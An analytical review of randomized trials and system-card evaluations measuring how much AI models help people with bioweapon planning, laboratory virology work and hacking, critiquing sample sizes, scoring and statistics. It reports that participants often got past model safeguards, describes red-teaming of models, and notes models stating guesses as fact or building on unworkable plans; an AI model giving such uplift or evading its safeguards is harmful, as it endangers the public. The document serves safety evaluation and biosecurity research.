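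Setting a narrow limit on AI's effect takes many participants. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, researchers would need about 325 people per group for a 90% chance of showing that AI adds less than 5 percentage points to the success rate. That is more than four times the size of the Active Site groups.

### Describing what happens instead of testing it

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a different lesson from how hard it is to reach adequate power. After their pilot at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also doubt that regulators currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and give observations of how people work with the AI as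 much weight as the numbers.

Their own observations make a good case for this. For example, the AI gave instructions to press a red button that didn't exist, a weakness that a success rate would have hidden. They also suggested a safeguard in which models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common biology equipment. Volunteers found the video and voice version distracting, and some said the later text model's long answers slowed them down. None of these findings needed a significance test, because a few clear cases are enough to show that a problem exists.

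Descriptive evidence can also explain a numerical result, as Rodriguez and colleagues' check of the Active Site notebooks did for the DNA task. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the numerical data for the same purpose.

The argument is much weaker when the question is whether AI helps, or by how much. Differences between people are a reason to randomize and recruit more participants. Skipping statistical tests doesn't remove those differences, and in small groups they can easily look like an effect of AI. The first attempt at Los Alamos ended with three successes to one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. After the second attempt, laboratory analysis confirmed the intended protein for three assisted participants and two controls. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe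 their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

Their rule for choosing a sample size doesn't solve this. They suggest that the number of people in the assisted group should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they say should be enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence isn't evidence of how often the AI helps. Even if the AI did help one person in 100, a group of 100 would include no such person 37% of the time. Researchers would also need a control group to know whether a lone success was due to the AI.

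Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better and hope several organisations will run large trials together. They object largely to forcing a complicated result into a yes or no, which researchers can avoid by reporting an estimate with its interval. In a pilot with ten people, the best use of the data is probably to describe in detail where the AI helped or misled them. Estimating how many more people would succeed with its help takes a much larger randomized trial.

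## Trials of planning and knowledge in biology and chemistry

Most uplift studies of biological weapons have been desk exercises in which participants write a plan or answer questions, with or without AI, and researchers score the results. The earliest controlled trials found no clear benefit from AI. Later ones have mostly found gains, although the tasks and scoring changed along with the models.

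### The first controlled studies

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American think-tank, described a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts judged how viable the plans were.

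The groups' scores did not differ significantly. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The assisted teams' plans still had major flaws that made success very unlikely. Participants used public versions of the models and complained about refusals, so the trial measured the help those products gave with their safeguards on. The trial also had so few teams in each condition that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

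OpenAI's study, also from 2024, avoided many refusals by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some biology training. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group could also use the model. On ten-point scales, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than the other experts for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

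With 25 people in each condition, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, a large effect. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with either no uplift or a useful amount. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups as easily as it could explain the gains themselves, although the experts' larger gains are sometimes cited as evidence that AI helps trained people most.

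A smaller trial by Esvelt (2025), reported in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, suggested that AI could also hinder people. Biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of a biological threat they hadn't studied. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and some were misled by facts the models had made up.

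### Anthropic's trials of plans and protocols

Anthropic has published trials in the system cards for its Claude models. In the earlier ones, novices drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Opus 4 about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic said in 2025 that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

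These trials were very small. Zhang and colleagues report that uplift studies before theirs typically had 8 to 10 participants. The rise from 2.1 to 2.5 is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4 helped people more than its predecessor did. Anthropic's two published ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 and 1.5, differ by more than that rise.

Anthropic later chose a harder task and better-trained participants. Biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, wrote a complete protocol for recreating a virus from synthetic DNA. In a 2025 trial, those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group with only the internet. Because the participants and task were different, comparing this ratio with the earlier 2.5 doesn't show whether the newer model was more or less helpful.

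In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported another trial of the same kind. Participants had 16 hours of working time. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric and checked it for 18 critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview by itself, with extra software tools.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days available | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
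|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

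It is hard to judge danger from an average of 4.3 failures, because a protocol works only if it has none. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, a group averaging 4.3 would write a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time. Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and a group averaging 1.8 would write a flawless protocol about 15% of the time. A few more improvements of the same size could therefore matter much more than this one did. Anthropic also stresses that the work would remain difficult for experts even with a perfect protocol.

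### What the system cards leave out

Anthropic's card gives the average rubric scores for the Mythos Preview trial only in a chart, so the control group's exact score is uncertain. The scores in circulation are 0.64 of the available points for the assisted group and 0.37 for the control group, an uplift ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts the control group at 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4.

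The ratio also could not have been much higher. If the control group really averaged 0.37, the ratio would have been only 2.7 even if every assisted participant had written a perfect protocol.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned participants at random, how much experience they had with AI, or whether the control group's search engine returned AI-written answers. It calls the difference from the control group significant but gives no p-value or margin of uncertainty. With groups of 6 and 12, a difference is significant on an ordinary test only if it exceeds about one standard deviation, so there is a serious risk that the reported difference overstates the true effect (the winner's curse).

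Differences between the groups also complicate comparisons between models. The group with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days instead of four to complete the 16 hours, or because the participants differed. Anthropic describes the version of Mythos Preview in the trial as "helpful-only", meaning it lacked the usual safeguards, but doesn't describe Opus 4.6 this way. If the Opus 4.6 group met refusals, those refusals could explain some of Mythos Preview's lead.

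### Estimating uplift without a control group

For novel weapons, Anthropic has relied more on expert judgement. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to produce a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent, and several outside experts graded each report. The card describes no control group. The graders had to judge from the finished report how much the model had helped and whether the plan could work. They rated no plan as both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed, and considered the results similar to those from earlier models.

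Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which stood for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Only two of the biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts praised it for compressing weeks of reading into one session, but criticised it for overcomplicating designs and stating guesses as confidently as facts.

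Researchers have done much less testing with participants in chemistry than in biology. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's evidence on chemical weapons came from two experts who red-teamed the model and reached conclusions similar to the biologists'. Two people's opinions are a poor basis for estimating how much the model would help anyone else.

By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, according to the model's system card. Plans in its trials continued to have flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes trial results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. The trial had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. No report in this trial or any earlier one scored above 3 out of 10 for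 feasibility.

The estimates of time saved suggested a much larger effect. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, which implies that the model made them roughly seven times faster. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model.

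These figures are weak evidence of uplift. Nobody attempted the task without AI, so the graders and participants had to imagine how the work would have gone without it. A model that helps someone produce an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 also hasn't necessarily brought them closer to an attack. The time saved could still matter to a team with the expertise to spot bad ideas and keep trying, since the team could test many more plans.

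thezvi agrees that the improvement was modest but doubts that this kind of trial would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability, and wants Anthropic to specify what score would change its mind. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to enlarge its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

What the results show also depends on which product the trial used. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but the publicly available Fable has stronger safeguards in biology. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. A trial of Mythos therefore gives a better idea of what the model can do than of what a member of the public could get from it.

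### Novices on eight sets of biology problems

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, is the most detailed public study of novices working at a desk. It used eight sets of biology tasks and models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The ten participants without a technical background worked on six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, and the 47 who could program mostly did one longer task each. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

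The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, which reflects a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. With a control-group accuracy of 5%, the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI, so even the lower figure is more than double the control group's.

The size of the gain varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
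|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The coding benchmark had two other tasks. The assisted group also did significantly better at one of them, which involved simulated laboratory equipment, but both groups scored zero on the other.

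Only one task in the study was 13 hours long, and AI made no significant difference on it, so describing the study as lasting up to 13 hours is accurate but could mislead. Of the 206 written and multiple-choice questions, 168 had a limit of 90 minutes. The evidence for uplift therefore comes mainly from problems much shorter than those an attacker would face.

It also comes from only ten people. Usually two of them attempted each of the 206 questions, an average of about 39 attempts per person. The answers are therefore much better evidence about these ten people than about novices in general.

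Assisted novices outscored experts on the two tests in the table and on a third, for which the text gives no figures. Experts led on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test by 32.5% to 25.3%. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests, three to six times as long as the experts. Because the study had no group of experts with AI, it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or simply improves everyone's scores.

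AI also made the novices more confident, sometimes without good reason. Assisted participants who said they were 100% sure averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for control participants who said the same, so AI brought people's confidence closer to their actual performance. But a novice who relied on that certainty in a real project would still be wrong more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues present the ease of getting past safeguards as one of their most striking findings. Their figure of 89.6% is the share of cases in which a language model found no complaints about refusals in participants' notes. It doesn't come from a survey question, and people may have met refusals without writing about them. The published percentages for the assisted group also match counts out of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

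When the researchers ran four models by themselves on Long-Form Virology, the task closest to a real threat, the safeguards had some effect, and two models refused most or all of the requests. Many of the shorter questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which a model has little reason to refuse. The study is therefore good evidence that safeguards don't prevent novices from learning useful biology, but much weaker evidence about how well they block plainly dangerous requests.

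### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has reported a large gain on a task like Anthropic's. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute tested this in a real laboratory, which can reveal mistakes that a grader would miss, so the result is potentially stronger evidence than a rubric score.

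How alarming the result is depends on the baseline rate as well as the ratio. A fivefold rise from 1% would still leave 95% of people unable to write a feasible protocol, while a fivefold rise from 15% would bring the share who could to 75%, or only 47% if the fivefold figure is an odds ratio.

### Why the results differ

Later trials found more uplift than the first ones, probably mainly because the models had improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first models able to write protocols that evaluators judged accurate to late 2024. RAND and OpenAI had published their results by then, so their participants used models that couldn't yet write such protocols. However, no trial has compared a 2024 model with a 2026 one on the same task with similar participants.

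Refusals alone don't explain why these trials got different results. They hindered RAND's teams, but OpenAI found no significant gain with a model that refused less, and Zhang and colleagues found a large gain with the safeguards on. The effect of refusals probably depends on how obviously dangerous the task is. A model is unlikely to refuse a novice who asks why some cells have died, but it will probably refuse a team that asks for help planning an attack.

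More time doesn't guarantee more uplift. RAND's participants had by far the most time and showed no clear benefit. But in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the assisted group's scores rose over time on most tasks while the control group's hardly changed, so a shorter time limit would have made AI look less useful. Extra time seems to help when the model can correct a participant's mistakes, but may not when the model is unreliable or participants already have the source they need.

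Differences in scoring may matter as much as differences between models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and a participant judges each one correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is 0.55⁵, or 5%. If AI raises accuracy on each statement to 77%, that chance rises to 27%. These figures are close to the real scores of 5.1% and 27.7%. A 1.4-fold improvement on each statement would then produce a fivefold improvement in the test score.

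A rubric with partial credit instead keeps the ratio low, because the control group can score fairly well with protocols that would still fail. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. The assisted group's answers needed fewer, so its lead isn't just a product of strict scoring.

Different definitions of success could also explain why non-experts in the UK study wrote feasible protocols while none of Anthropic's biologists wrote a complete one. Anthropic chose a virus that is difficult even for specialists and treated any of 18 mistakes as a failure. More people would succeed with the same model if the virus were simpler or the test covered only part of the process.

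People who know little about a subject may find a model more useful but miss more of its mistakes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has studied cold war weapons programmes, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Anthropic's specialists found Mythos Preview most useful in the subjects they knew least about, but one of them warned that they might have been missing its mistakes there. The model didn't always correct trained biologists either. In the trial of catastrophic plans, graders found cases in which it developed a participant's unworkable idea further without questioning it.

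## Trials in the laboratory

A plan that graders approve may still fail when a beginner tries it, and few studies have tested this in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as very small (ten participants or fewer), very short, or both. One was the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is useful mainly for showing what went wrong. The largest study so far is the Active Site trial, by Hong and colleagues.

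### A pilot with ten novices

The Los Alamos study came out of a collaboration with OpenAI to prepare for developing safeguards, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Romero-Severson and colleagues asked each volunteer to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and supplied all the materials and equipment. Five volunteers could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the team encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode. The other five had only the internet, where they could read scientific papers, suppliers' instructions and blogs.

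The work took three days. On the first day, all five assisted participants and four of the five controls got the new DNA into the bacteria. The apparent uplift on the first attempt depends mostly on the second day, when the nine remaining participants had to grow the bacteria and switch on production of the protein. Three of the five assisted participants managed this, but only one of the four controls did. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

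Participants who failed could try again, but the paper is inconsistent about how many controls had succeeded after both attempts. It reports one additional success, which would bring the total to two out of five, but gives the total as three. Because the study is so small, this difference of one person would change the uplift ratio after both attempts from 1.3 to 2 if two is the correct total.

Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the team observe more of the procedure, but it made the comparison less clear. A hint from an expert gives a control participant something the internet didn't provide, which makes uplift look smaller. Coaching in how to question the AI makes uplift look larger, because a lone attacker wouldn't have a coach.

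The type of chatbot also mattered. The early video and audio version gave instructions to press buttons that didn't exist, and switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem. Two studies of "ChatGPT" from the same year could therefore reach different conclusions just because participants used different versions.

### How the Active Site trial worked

The Active Site trial gave its 153 participants no technical help. Hong and colleagues recruited the participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events. Their average age was about 24, and 81% were undergraduates. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

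The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received safety training but no instruction in using the laboratory equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked and work on several at once. The 77 people in the assisted group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The 76 people in the control group had internet access with AI tools blocked.

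An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups, which worked in separate spaces. Laboratory staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI, mostly with instruments such as a machine that counted live cells.

The first task, measuring small amounts of liquid, was meant to be a warm-up that everyone had to pass. So few people passed at first that on the second day the researchers lowered the standard for moving on. They also let anyone still failing after ten days continue to the next tasks.

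The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represent building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants didn't use the product of one task in the next. For safety, Hong and colleagues used unrelated materials in each task. They also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so someone who failed to assemble DNA could still produce the virus. The virus can't reproduce on its own, and Active Site says it is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Completing all three tasks is therefore easier than completing a real project from start to finish.

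The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Employees of several developers also helped with the study's design and operations. These companies would have welcomed a reassuring result, but independent randomisation, blinded assessment and an analysis plan registered before anyone knew who had used AI made it hard to bias the trial towards one. The analysis code is public.

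### Success on the whole sequence and on each task

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four assisted participants (5.2%) and five controls (6.6%) did so. The table also includes the two other tasks.

| Task | Control group | Assisted group | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
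| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The assisted group did better on four of the five tasks. The exception, assembling DNA, was one of the three tasks that counted towards the main outcome. A problem with this one task could lower the main result however much AI helped with the others, because only the 12 assisted participants who completed it could have completed the whole sequence.

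Active Site says the results for the whole sequence differed from those for the single tasks because the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances for the three core tasks. That would be true if success on one task were unrelated to success on another. The rates in the table would then predict about one success in the control group and one or two in the assisted group. The actual numbers were five and four, which suggests that the same capable people tended to succeed at everything. The main outcome therefore reflects the performance of a few strong participants more than that of the typical novice.

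The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues found a p-value of 0.059 when they included everyone and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the assisted group and 62.5% of the controls succeeded (p = 0.025). Both p-values come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double them, which would put the second almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold.

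### Faster success at growing cells

The assisted group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, with a 95% interval of one to 11 days. Half of the assisted group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. Successful participants in the assisted group typically needed three attempts, compared with four for the controls.

It would be wrong to conclude that AI made each successful person six days faster. The six-day figure compares average times of 39.3 and 33.3 days, and these averages treat people who hadn't succeeded by the end as having taken the full 53 days. A group's average therefore falls when more of its members succeed, even if nobody works faster. Suppose successful people in both groups took 28 days, which is roughly what the control group's figures imply. The extra successes in the assisted group would still produce a gap of more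 than three days:

0.135 × (53 − 28) ≈ 3.4 days

So probably about half of the gap reflects more people succeeding. The rest may reflect people getting there faster.

Extra speed could still matter for misuse. Someone who learns a skill in four weeks instead of six has more time for the next step and may be less likely to give up. But the trial found no significant time saving on the harder core tasks, which most people never completed.

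### Planned and unplanned analyses

The encouraging results for AI come mostly from analyses that carried less weight in the plan, or weren't in it at all. Researchers who look at their data in enough ways will usually find something that favours one group, so it helps to know when they chose each analysis:

- **Before the trial began:** Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, the one-sided test and the intermediate milestones.
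- **During the trial, before they knew who had used AI:** they registered a detailed analysis plan. It treated success on individual tasks as secondary and the time to success as exploratory. It also included checks on whether reasoning ability or previous experience changed the effect of AI.
- **After seeing the results:** they added the model that combines all five tasks.

The comparisons between heavy and light users of AI or YouTube weren't in the plan either. Hong and colleagues describe the step-by-step results as exploratory.

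The combined model estimates a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. AI probably helped somewhat, but this isn't strong enough evidence to be confident that it did.

Active Site's summary reports the completion rates for the core sequence and then gives a range in which uplift probably lies, 0.69 to 2.4, which comes from the model rather than the planned comparison. Without the model's assumptions, the range starts at 0.24, so the data alone are compatible with AI hindering participants much more than the summary suggests.

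### Getting started and getting finished

The assisted group was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the exception being the final step of the DNA task. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because Active Site counted the steps differently. The statistical model for each task gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

Many of these steps required little skill. For four of the 22, participants only had to report that they had started a task. For another three, they only had to request materials, whether or not those were the right ones. If the group with AI did better on these seven steps, that suggests AI made people more willing to begin or helped them work out how. This matters because attackers have to start before they can cause harm, but it isn't evidence that AI made participants better at the laboratory work.

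In the DNA task, assisted participants made their first request for materials sooner than the controls did, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The answers they got quickly from AI were often wrong.

The results for the milestones were similar. In the cell task, 75% of the assisted group and 65% of the controls reached the milestone. In the task of measuring genetic material, the figures were 18% and 9%, a larger relative gap than for full success. In the virus task, the figure was 13% for each group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

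The virus milestone was also a poor halfway mark, because 14 assisted participants produced enough virus to succeed but only ten reached the milestone. The researchers measured success and the milestone differently, and they had lowered the threshold for success without changing the milestone.

### Why benchmark scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues chose AI models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including one that tests planning for DNA assembly. Yet DNA assembly was the only task on which the assisted group succeeded less often than the controls. A model could evidently do well on questions about such work without helping a novice do it.

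The clearest benefit of AI assistance was in growing cells, and many assisted participants went wrong in choosing DNA fragments. One common explanation, that chatbots can't supply tacit knowledge, predicts close to the opposite. It implies that AI should help least with growing cells, which requires careful sterile technique and an eye for unhealthy cells, and most with choosing fragments, which people can do entirely on a computer.

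Participants had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 DNA fragments and choose a method for joining them. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found that of the 60 assisted participants who requested materials, 27 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and another four had the right fragments but the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

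If all 60 had used the right fragments and method, and had then succeeded in the laboratory as often as those 29 did, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the assisted group, compared with 18% of the controls, and the uplift ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. This rough estimate is probably too high, since those 29 may have been unusually good at laboratory work.

Bad advice is a plausible reason for the low uplift, but even with better advice, the trial would probably have been too small to detect an improvement in completing the core sequence. If better advice had doubled the number of assisted participants who completed it, from four to eight, the comparison would have been eight against five controls. The counts for measuring genetic material were the same, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

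We can't tell from the assisted group's counts whether the AI made people worse at choosing fragments than they would have been with only the internet. Controls had to make the same choice, and most of them failed the task too. The chats show that the models gave wrong advice, but not what participants would have done without it.

### What novices missed and what they failed to ask

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong or incomplete, and don't know what to ask next. Benchmarks don't reveal this problem because experts usually write the questions, using precise terms and including the information the model needs. A novice may ask the same question vaguely or leave out a necessary detail.

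Rodriguez and colleagues found support for this in the chats, where participants wrote poor prompts and mid-2025 models responded badly to them. Better training for participants would address the first problem and better models the second, but the trial can't show which would have helped more.

Hong and colleagues also point to participants who made little use of the models' abilities, such as the 40% who never uploaded an image. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could count uploads only for the OpenAI and Google models. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all AI use, but its data didn't include files, so some of the 40% may have uploaded images to Claude.

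Participants sent the AI an average of 23 prompts a day and used it more than any single website. But people who used it more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. Each increase of one standard deviation in use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73. That interval is too wide to show that using AI more doesn't help, since heavy use could have more than doubled the odds.

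Reasoning ability had a clearer link with success. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of growing cells successfully. Participants with access to AI had about 1.8 times the odds of those without it on the same task. The reasoning result calls for some caution because only 127 people took the test, and they took it at the end of the trial. Still, AI seems to have made about as much difference on this task as an ordinary difference in reasoning ability between participants.

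The assisted group kept watching YouTube videos even with chatbots available. If demonstrations teach hands-on skills better than text does, the control group already had some of the best help available, and a text-based chatbot had less to add. An AI that could watch someone work and correct them might add much more, provided it recognised equipment better than the version tested at Los Alamos, which described buttons that did not exist.

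If novices mainly lacked hands-on skill, better chatbots might change little, but if wrong advice was a major cause, uplift could rise quickly as models improve. The transcript analysis makes the second possibility more likely for assembling DNA. No equally detailed public account exists of where people went wrong in the virus task.

### Newer models and trained scientists

Nobody has yet published a randomized laboratory trial of 2026 models, or one that compares trained scientists with and without AI. The Active Site result applies to novices using models that are now more than a year old.

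Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but people who get past one obstacle can still fail at the next. More people would reach the practical part of the DNA task with the right fragments, and some would then fail at the bench. Hong and colleagues also note that their participants couldn't benefit from newer AI systems built for biology, which make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences.

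Time is the main obstacle to keeping laboratory evidence up to date. In an essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Setting it up had taken four people more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model.

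He argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, more than the trial.

Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat on a new model, but Righetti replies that they lose much of their value once models beat experts on them, and that most of a trial's costs are fixed. Once researchers have recruited participants, he says, letting them use an additional model is straightforward. That is true for measuring the effect of having several models available, but measuring each model's effect separately would require a separate, large group for each.

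A repeat of the trial would start from better information. Experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and researchers now have measured success rates for five tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. A future trial will still need its own control group, because its participants may differ in ability and the internet will have changed.

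Trials with experts will be harder to design. Righetti points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that researchers would struggle to define success for novel work. Researchers can check whether a novice has grown healthy cells, but there may be no agreed test for whether a new design would work, and testing a dangerous one could be unacceptable. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. Active Site suggests extending its method to doctoral students, chemical synthesis and AI tools for biological design.

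Hong and colleagues contrast their result with demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. They suggest that experts benefit more because they can judge the AI's suggestions and ask better questions. That may be right, but a demonstration doesn't show what the same researchers would have achieved without the AI. Giving experts an unfamiliar but harmless laboratory task, with half of them assigned to work without AI, would be a safer first step than studying novel weapons.

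## Trials of hacking, fraud and persuasion

A chatbot can attack a practice computer network, write a scam email or argue with a stranger, but it can't grow cells in a laboratory. Trials of digital harms therefore cost less than laboratory trials, and their tasks can be closer to the real act. The AI can attempt the whole task without a human participant, which affects how we interpret the results.

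### Meta's hacking exercise

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model made people better at hacking (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). The volunteers were 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking a simulated target without the model, then an hour attacking a different target of similar difficulty with it.

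With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either exercise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, concludes that neither group showed significant uplift over the open internet.

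Because everyone worked without the model first, the comparison mixes up help from the AI with learning from the first exercise:

change between stages = effect of AI + effect of practice + effect of any difference in difficulty

A novice might complete 2 phases in the first hour and 2.4 in the second just from learning how such exercises work. That would be a 20% improvement, close to what Meta found, even if the model contributed nothing. Practice would probably also help novices more than experts, which matches the results.

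Other influences could have hidden real uplift. Wan and colleagues suggest that some participants felt rushed in the second stage because it ran into their meetings. Others may have let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. These problems would make the model look less useful than it was, and it is unclear whether they outweighed the opposite effect of practice. The study could also detect only large effects, so it is weak evidence about whether even this 2024 model gave uplift.

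If half of the participants had started with the AI, the effect of practice would have cancelled out on average. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a balanced design like this to study how people repair vulnerable software. Participants have up to 30 minutes per task and can search the web throughout, but can use an AI assistant only on some tasks. They can run visible tests as often as they like. Hidden tests then check the final answer, in case a repair passes the visible tests without removing the flaw.

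### Novices and experts on the same programs

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled trial of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Defenders use this skill to analyse malicious software, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses. In the trial, 24 novices and 24 experts each studied two small programs in random order, using AI for one of them, chosen at random. The available models were from the GPT-4o generation and were already old when the results came out.

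Participants wrote an explanation of each program, which two researchers graded out of 8. The main measure was the understanding rate, which is the grade divided by the minutes spent. AI raised the novices' average from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of 98% using the unrounded figures (p = 0.03). The experts' rate hardly changed. Some experts lost time to wrong AI answers, particularly about vulnerabilities.

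Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure is close to the average of 0.04 and 0.07, so it probably includes the assisted work by mistake.

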